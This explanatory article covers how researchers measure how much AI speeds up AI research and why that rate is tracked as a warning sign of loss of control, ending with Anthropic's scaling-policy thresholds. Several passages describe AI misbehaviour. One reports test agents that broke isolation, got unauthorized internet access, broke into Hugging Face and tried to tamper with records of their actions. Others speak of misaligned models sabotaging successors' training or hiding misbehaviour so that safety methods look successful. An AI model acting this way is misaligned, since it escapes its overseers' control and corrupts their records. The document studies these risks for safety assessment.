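# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, as an indicator of loss-of-control risk

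## What an AI research acceleration multiplier is

An AI research acceleration multiplier is an estimate of how many times faster artificial intelligence advances because AI systems help build it. If developers using AI make as much progress in six months as they would have made in a year without it, the multiplier is 2. If AI makes no difference, the multiplier is 1. People who study the risks of advanced AI want to track this number because very fast progress could produce AI systems that no one can reliably control. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a multiplier of 2 as a threshold in its risk assessments.

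Every figure for the multiplier is an inference, because nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI. Engineers, managers and forecasters also use "speed-up" for at least six different quantities, and the largest can be more than ten times the smallest at the same company in the same month.

### What makes AI better

Developers build a model by running a training algorithm over a large body of data on thousands of specialised chips. They can improve the next model by using more computing power for that run (training compute), or by finding better methods and data so that each unit of computing power achieves more (algorithmic efficiency). The training compute of the most powerful models was growing about fourfold a year when Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might speed up its own development, gave a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Algorithmic efficiency has grown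 at least as fast. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. That figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty, and much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

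Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by having ideas and testing them, which takes both research labour and experiment compute (the chips used for experiments rather than final training runs). If a company doubled its research staff without buying more chips, researchers would soon have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Davidson pointed out that better prompting, light retraining and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) need few large experiments, yet a single such improvement can raise performance in some domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

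To put all this on one scale, researchers use effective compute. Davidson set it out in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also from 2023:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

One arithmetic operation of training with 2025 methods might achieve as much as ten with 2020 methods, which would give the 2025 developer ten times the effective compute from the same chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so if training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and efficiency by a factor of 6, effective compute grows by a factor of 24.

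The scale is less well defined than the formula suggests. "The same capability" has no definite meaning until someone picks a test of capability, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges about its own model. The gain from a new method can also depend on how much compute is used, in which case no single number describes how much better the method is. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small training scale and 26 times as efficient at a training scale thirty times larger.

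### How AI help feeds back

AI systems contribute to this process mainly as research labour, by writing code, running and debugging experiments, and increasingly suggesting what to try next. This produces better algorithms sooner, which makes the next generation of AI systems more capable and able to take over more of the research. In Davidson's model, AI also speeds up chip design and the wider economy, which pays for the training runs, but these effects are slower.

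A loop of this kind accelerates progress only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the research effort of the one before. Davidson's talk included a toy case: one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the results double the AI's efficiency, so two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, and progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows.

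### The progress multiplier

In a 2023 report, Davidson had already made the comparison that the multiplier is based on. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In his best-guess scenario, this took about 12 years if only humans did the research, and about 5 if partly capable AI contributed along the way.

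Two years later, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) named and defined the "AI R&D progress multiplier". The paper is part of the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development. The multiplier compares how fast the leading AI project would make algorithmic progress with and without using AI in its algorithmic research, assuming no significant increase in compute in either case. If five weeks of work without AI bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with it, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a multiplier of 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. They guessed 2,000 for an AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

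This is an algorithmic progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland restricted it to software because the feedback is strongest there. A developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to reach mass production. The overall progress multiplier is lower because it also counts growth in training compute, which AI does little to speed up in the short run.

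At the growth rates above, an algorithmic multiplier of 2 produces an overall multiplier of roughly 1.56. If AI help doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, developers get two years of efficiency gains in one year, a factor of 6 × 6 = 36. Training compute still grows 4 times, so effective compute grows 144 times. At the old pace of 24 times a year, that growth would have taken about 1.56 years. Anyone who says that "AI progress has doubled" needs to make clear whether they mean algorithmic progress or overall progress.

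In both versions the denominator is the pace research would have had without AI. Using last year's pace instead is an easy mistake, but that pace already included some AI help, and companies have since changed their staff and chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who defined the multiplier, stipulate that the project without AI has the researchers it would have hired had past growth continued, so the multiplier isn't inflated when a company stops recruiting because AI does the work. The AI Futures Project, where both of them work, for some time modelled the present pace as equal to the human-only pace. It dropped that assumption in 2026 because it judged that AI was by then speeding up research noticeably. The group has also revised a past value of the multiplier, lowering its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the *AI 2027* scenario began. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already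 forecast smaller speed-ups for the period before coding is fully automated.

### From a faster task to a faster team

Most evidence about AI help concerns how much sooner someone finishes a task, which is very different from the progress multiplier. Suppose a team spends half its time on coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments, reading results and attending meetings, and AI makes only the coding three times as fast. Work that used to take 40 hours now takes 20 ÷ 3 hours for the coding plus 20 hours for the rest, or about 26.7 hours, so the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other 20 hours would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

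The limit applies to a fixed list of tasks, but people change what they work on when some tasks start taking less time. Suppose the team still works 40 hours, split evenly between coding and everything else. It now finishes coding that would have taken 60 hours without AI, plus 20 hours of other work. Together, that work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so the team can truthfully report that AI makes it twice as fast, even though the same tools make it only 1.5 times as fast on the original list.

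METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has named these quantities. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the list people would have worked through before AI (1.5 here). Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the list they work through now (2 here). Uplift in value, the gain in how much the work is worth, lies between the two. Where it lies depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of everything else. If the worth of the team's week is the square root of the product of coding output and other output, a formula METR uses for illustration, it rises by a factor of about 1.73. METR shows in an accompanying mathematical note that this ordering holds for people who divide their time sensibly and know where AI helps them. Real people misjudge where AI helps them, so the ordering can fail.

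The gap between time saved and value gained widens as AI cuts the time some tasks take to almost nothing. METR's staff use "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, such as building a polished dashboard when a rough chart would have been enough. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that 3.5 of 8 finished code changes from one employee were work that the employee would not have done without AI. It estimated a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13 on AI-assisted coding by seven METR staff, which its author regards as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Technical workers in a separate METR survey also reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

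The limit of 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives in the example applies to doing the same tasks faster, but research in particular can also speed up through a better choice of tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress even if it wrote no code and code-writing took half of everyone's time, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. How much this helps today depends on whether AI has such judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing goals.

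### Labour acceleration and the share of work done by AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes about AI risk, has tried to account for the shifting task list by asking what a company would accept in exchange for its AI tools. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defines serial labour acceleration as the X at which a company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but everyone working X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. This measure gives little weight to Cadillac tasks, because a company would give up little speed to keep them. Its drawback is that the trade is hypothetical, so no one can observe what a company would choose.

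In parallel labour acceleration, X multiplies the number of people at the company rather than their speed. The company again has no AI, and the new people have the same skills and knowledge as the existing staff. A given X is worth much less than it would be as a multiple of speed, because ten people cannot take ten successive steps of an investigation at once, and they have to keep each other informed. An AI system that works like many extra junior staff could therefore produce as much code as one that makes each researcher faster, but lead to a very different amount of progress.

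The share of work done by AI is the easiest of these figures to collect but the hardest to interpret. A company where AI writes 90% of the code does not necessarily move ten times faster, because its staff may spend their time deciding what to ask for and checking the results, and much of the code may be code they would not have written without AI. Greenblatt sees no good way to convert such a share into serial labour acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which suggests metrics that companies could collect, therefore proposes tracking the extent of automation and the rate of AI progress separately.

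None of the labour measures directly measures progress. Researchers who work faster still share the same compute for experiments, and a gain per employee leaves out any research that AI does on its own.

### Without which AI?

These ratios all compare work with AI to work without it, but authors define "without AI" differently. Greenblatt's current definition allows no AI, or only AI from 2020. His earlier post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* allowed any AI publicly available in January 2023. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude only AI from after 2024.

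Measuring against a later baseline gives a lower multiplier. Suppose the AI tools of 2020 did nothing for a research team, while the tools of January 2023 made it 1.05 times as fast as with no AI, the tools of 2024 made it 1.2 times as fast, and today's make it 1.8 times as fast. The team's acceleration today is then 1.8 relative to no AI or 2020 tools, about 1.7 relative to January 2023 tools, and 1.5 relative to 2024 tools. The overall progress multiplier also falls with a later baseline, but by less, because labour is only part of what drives progress.

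Time saved on current tasks is the measure most sensitive to what "without AI" means. People now take on work they lack the skill for, and without any AI some of it would take them months or never get done, so the ratio has no upper limit. If the baseline allows them a 2024 chatbot, the ratio may fall to an ordinary size. The share of work done by AI involves no such comparison, but measuring it still requires deciding whether the autocomplete of 2020 counts as AI.

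A stricter reading of "no AI" would also rule out using models to write training data and grade other models' answers, as developers now do. A reader of Greenblatt's earlier post objected that training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might not work at all without this. A company barred from it could therefore fall far behind, and AI would already count as a huge accelerator. Kokotajlo and Lifland permit AI in a "static role", such as producing synthetic data, but don't allow it to improve the training process or the choice of experiments. Greenblatt replied to the reader that he counts only work that employees do or would otherwise do. That matches what most people mean by help, but the same reader pointed out a drawback: an AI that was mediocre at staff work but superb at mass-producing training material could cause very rapid progress while barely raising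 the multiplier.

### Several true numbers from one workplace

*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives Greenblatt's best guesses for the start of April 2026. The first three rows describe work at the leading AI companies, and the engineering figure of 1.6 is specifically for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Quantity | What it compares | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Human time on one well-suited task, without and with AI | 3–10x for many tasks |
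| Current-work acceleration | Time to do all of one's present work, without and with AI | 3–20x |
| Serial acceleration of engineering | AI tools against engineers who work faster without them | 1.6x |
| Overall progress multiplier | Pace of AI progress with and without AI help | 1.15–1.2x |

These figures are one informed outsider's guesses, and he presented them as guesses. But the reasons they fall down the column would hold even if every figure were somewhat off. People now take on many tasks because AI is good at them, and the engineering figure excludes that effect. Engineering is only part of research labour. Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour, and it makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. Later that month, after Anthropic announced a stronger model called Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimated the serial acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.75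 for research engineering and 1.55 for labour as a whole.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Greenblatt calculates that if this factor of four were a serial labour acceleration, overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times faster, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.

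The figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff poll probably doesn't measure the gain in value. Anthropic says the poll asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on regardless, which is close to uplift on old tasks. If that is right, the gain in value would be 4 or higher, because uplift on old tasks is the lowest of METR's three measures, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat below 4. METR (2026) suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are instead thinking of the tasks they do now, including Cadillac tasks.

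## How faster AI research could lead to loss of control

AI companies cannot use past cases to estimate how likely they are to lose control of their systems, because no developer has yet reached a lasting state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop its systems. Waiting for such a case would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. People who assess it therefore look for an intermediate metric, a condition they can measure now that lies on the path to the harm. The progress multiplier is one candidate.

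Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. Large releases of radiation are too rare to count, so they estimate core damage frequency instead, which is how often, per year of operation, a reactor's fuel would overheat and suffer severe damage. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which pumps, valves and operators would then have to fail, and combine the failure rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Pumps and valves have broken often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, and a few reactor cores have melted, whereas nobody has failure rates for the steps between fast AI research and loss of control. Nearly every large release from a reactor also has to involve core damage first, but people could lose control of AI whatever the multiplier on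 research speed.

### From faster research to weaker control

One reason to track the multiplier is that faster progress could leave developers less time to test each model. Suppose a developer builds a new model every year and spends three months testing it. If overall progress becomes four times as fast, a year's worth of capability gains takes three months. The developer must then either spend all three months testing or start using models it has tested less.

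Faster AI research also leaves everyone else less time to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can speed up some threats more than the measures against them. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. The mismatch is smaller in computer security, where attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI.

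Automating AI research speeds it up but also reduces human involvement. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop on this subject, held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants were concerned that people would have less time to respond to new capabilities and would be less able to understand and control the research itself. Automated research would probably produce less output that people can read, and competition would push companies to move on before anyone had read it. Anthropic already describes human code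 review as a bottleneck, and a company could clear such a bottleneck by reviewing less.

When AI research moves quickly, safeguards can fall behind. A monitoring system that catches one model's attempts to cheat may miss those of a model two generations later, which may arrive before anyone has updated the system. AI that does the research also has access to the next model. If it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it could tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic describes a milder route to the same result, in which the rare misbehaviour of present models becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It considers this one possibility, and another that well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed.

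*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) combines these concerns in the idea of an oversight gap, which is the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Oversight means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. If 100 code changes a week need a careful reading and all of them get one, the gap is zero. If AI raises the number to 800 and reviewers now read 300, the gap is 500, even though the reviewers are doing three times as much as before.

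The need for oversight can also grow even if the amount of work doesn't. If progress is faster, a decision to train the next model leads to a larger jump in capability, so a mistake does more harm. Researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. And a company that could afford proper review may still decide it is too expensive.

Automation can also narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them. These bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so this is a useful gain, but the review would still have missed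 about two thirds. Two companies with the same multiplier can therefore have very different oversight gaps.

### When progress feeds on itself

All of this gets harder to manage if the acceleration sustains itself, because the developer then has less time at each step than at the last. In the extreme case, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, years of progress take months or less. Whether better software alone could cause one depends mainly on a quantity called r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, either because each automated researcher needs half the computing power or because each is more capable.

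Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the total research done so far doubles, software improves by a factor of 2^r, so the AI researchers now get through 2^r times as much work each month. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as the last doubling did. The time it takes, relative to the last doubling, is therefore

2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Davidson's example of AI systems writing papers also depended on whether r is above 1.

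Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does this roughly for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns readers to take that figure with an especially large grain of salt. It gives more weight to Epoch AI's statistical estimates for particular fields:

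| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning Atari-style tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress. For that estimate, Epoch AI measured research input by counting the researchers in the field, which ignores any change in how good they were. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a value of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 for chess, where the data are best. Even that estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. Google DeepMind considers the evidence for runaway growth inconclusive but thinks developers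 should prepare for it.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. It raises them, perhaps doubling them because better training methods combine with later improvements such as fine-tuning, and perhaps doubling them again because new software makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software gains came while researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, and a fixed supply might limit what they can test. Each adjustment is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would keep accelerating if people did nothing to slow it.

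Newer estimates of r are somewhat higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But other bottlenecks may well appear. Besides the shortage of experiment compute, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are.

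An r below 1 would not make full automation safe. Forethought works through a case in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. It counts doublings of software rather than of research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software that can already do all AI research still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

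### Why a multiplier of 2 does not settle the question

The multiplier measures how much faster progress is at a given time, not whether the next improvement will come sooner or later than the last. Suppose two companies have software that would double every 12 months without AI. At both, AI now does all the research and has cut the time to 6 months, so both have an algorithmic progress multiplier of 2. But if r is 0.7 at the first company and 1.5 at the second, the first company's next two doublings will take about 8 and 11 months, while the second's will take about 4.8 and 3.8 months.

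A company could reach a high multiplier just by gaining a very large workforce. Forethought roughly guesses that AI able to do all AI research would cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two months, because a developer could run so many copies at once. That would be a multiplier of about 3 to 6, whatever the value of r.

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a criterion that also applies while people and AI share the work:

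R_AI = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R_AI is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and when it is below 1, the improvement's effect fades. R_AI is like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which indicates whether each case causes more than one new case but not how many people are ill.

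If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, R_AI is 0.75 and gains fade. If the company gets better at using AI-generated research and χ rises to 0.9, R_AI rises to 1.35, even if the AI's capabilities stay the same. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't change R_AI, because it speeds up everything, including how quickly the easy discoveries run out. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in capability is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the process has become self-amplifying.

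The same is true of growth that AI itself causes. In Burtsev's equations, the speed-up from AI reflects all the feedback that has built up so far, while R_AI depends on what the next improvement will add, so the two can differ widely. In one scenario, R_AI rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back below it well before AI reaches a milestone labelled artificial general intelligence. Getting from there to superintelligence still takes 12 years instead of the 72 it would take without feedback, so progress is about six times as fast even though R_AI is below 1 throughout. In the fastest scenario, R_AI is already 3.75 at the start, before feedback has sped anything up. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and there are not yet data to determine them.

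The onset of self-amplification is hard to see for two further reasons. First, an improvement cannot help with further research until it is part of a working successor, so the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can build on each other. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress. Second, improvements spread between companies, so a multiplier measured inside one company can miss self-amplification across the field. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, every company has an R_AI below 1, but the field as a whole is self-amplifying because each company builds on the others' advances.

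In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether AI's acceleration of AI research is now self-sustaining. They calculate that it is if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From what AI companies report about their engineers, they estimate that the figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents came into use, and is rising. Research productivity doubles after about eight points of progress at 9% a point, and after about five at 15%. A company that knows only that its productivity has doubled therefore cannot tell whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. It also needs to know how many points of progress the doubling took.

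The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on productivity reports, which are easy to misread. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say several things might stop one early, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

More data may not settle the matter soon. The CSET workshop's participants had at least four pictures of automation in mind:

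- AI takes over ever more of the research, and the gains compound into an explosion.
- AI takes over ever more of the research, but discoveries become too hard to find and progress levels off.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else, as in Amdahl's law.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central even if it is fast.

A multiplier of 2 is compatible with all four. Toner and colleagues found that people on each side could also explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Both sides still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

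### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about what a large acceleration in AI progress would lead to. It is one of the few attempts to quantify the link between faster AI progress and harm. The survey covered 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in general forecasting competitions.

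The survey defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This definition compares the pace with an earlier period, whereas a progress multiplier of 3 compares it with the same period without AI. A huge increase in spending on chips would count, but both groups thought that unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made to models after their initial training.

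The AI experts gave the acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups then estimated the probability again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Much of the disagreement between the groups was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. Either group would have learned little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027.

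The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

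The two groups therefore agreed that acceleration raises the risk, though they disagreed enormously about how high it would then be. Their agreement supports using acceleration as a warning sign, but their answers cannot be used to convert a multiplier into a probability of harm. The evidence is also thin, because there were only 18 respondents, some seem to have understood the definitions differently, and none of the four events was loss of control itself.

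### Losing control at an ordinary pace

One objection to the proxy is that control could fail while the multiplier is still low. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan, Winter and colleagues also report that the productivity gains from automated research were still too small at the time to set off an intelligence explosion.

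More gradual failures are also possible. A company could hand its research over to AI that works no faster than the people it replaces, perhaps because it is cheaper. The multiplier would then stay near 1 while people understood less and less of the research. Or the company could make its models much more capable by spending more on training compute, which the multiplier excludes because it measures only AI's contribution.

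The usual reply is that no single metric has to cover every route. Developers also test directly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and can investigate incidents like the one at OpenAI whatever the multiplier is. Speed also affects how much damage a failure does. If a containment system fails while progress is slow, the developer may have months to repair it before a more capable model arrives, but if progress is ten times as fast, the next model may be in use before anyone understands what went wrong. This is a good argument for tracking the multiplier alongside other measures, but it also means that a low multiplier is weak evidence of safety.

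### Acceleration without loss of control

The opposite objection is that the multiplier could rise without control weakening, since AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it performed as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

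If safety research sped up as much as the rest of AI research, a developer could do as much of it for each new level of capability as it does today. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much safety research has no such score. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that this may make safety harder to speed up than capability, though they treat the question as open. A model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful, and an automated researcher aiming for a good result might then make models look safer without making them safer. Some safeguards also take a fixed amount of time. Watching how a model behaves over six months of use takes six months even if researchers become twice as productive, and a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would still need a year.

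Institutions could also slow the effects of fast research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. The essay also calls resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It writes that even AI that builds its own successors could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows, or learn a drug's effects over decades without waiting decades.

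Kapoor and colleagues also question how well current tests show that AI is close to automating its own research. Most of these tests use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between its performance on them and on open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an automated system's paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. A workshop is easier to get into than the conference itself, so the two findings are compatible.

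If the gap persists, a high multiplier might come from AI that is very good at making training code more efficient but mediocre at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by modelling "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some thought that AI able to automate its own research would obviously be able to do much else. Others expected it to need new data and slow trial and error in each field, which would give governments time to respond.

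Slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs or medicine. An AI system that does research inside a company already has access to computers, code and the training of its successor, and it does not need hospitals or governments to adopt it first. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. Resilience would still help at that point, because an escaped AI system can do less damage to well-defended targets, but it would not give the developer back control of its own research.

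## Setting a threshold

A company that tracks the multiplier as a warning sign has to decide in advance what value calls for action. A rule such as "We will act when AI doubles the pace of progress" leaves most of the decision open. "Progress" could mean better algorithms, more capable models or more productive staff. The company could compare today's pace with a fixed period in the past, or with its estimate of how this year would have gone without AI. It also has to decide how long a doubling must last, whether a doubling counts if AI didn't cause it, and how to respond, which could mean anything from publishing a report to halting development.

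Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, gives the most detailed answers. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in 2024 and has reworded it four times since.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic first worded the threshold in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could cross the threshold in two ways. It could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this as two years' worth of growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model within one year, based on the average growth rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It put that rate at roughly 35 times a year, so two years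 of growth would be 35 × 35 = 1,225 times, which it rounded to about 1,000.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the two tests into separate levels, each with its own safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). An AI system might replace a new recruit long before it doubled the pace of the whole field, so a single level for both made little sense. At the lower level, called AI R&D-4, Anthropic worried mainly about AI sabotaging the company's work. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. By February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached this level unless it relied on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

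Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the entry-level researcher test and gave sabotage its own threshold, which doesn't depend on the speed of research. The threshold for AI research became whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant growth in aggregate capabilities. The difference is large because, by Greenblatt's conversion, even a fourfold gain in labour would not double overall progress.

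### The July 2026 wording

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and again gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. Because the test is about what the models could do, Anthropic could cross the threshold without replacing anyone or changing its pace of research. The test is also hard to meet, because the models would fail it if there were a single essential research job they could not do.

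The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also double the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
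- AI's role must be plausible: the doubling has to look "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

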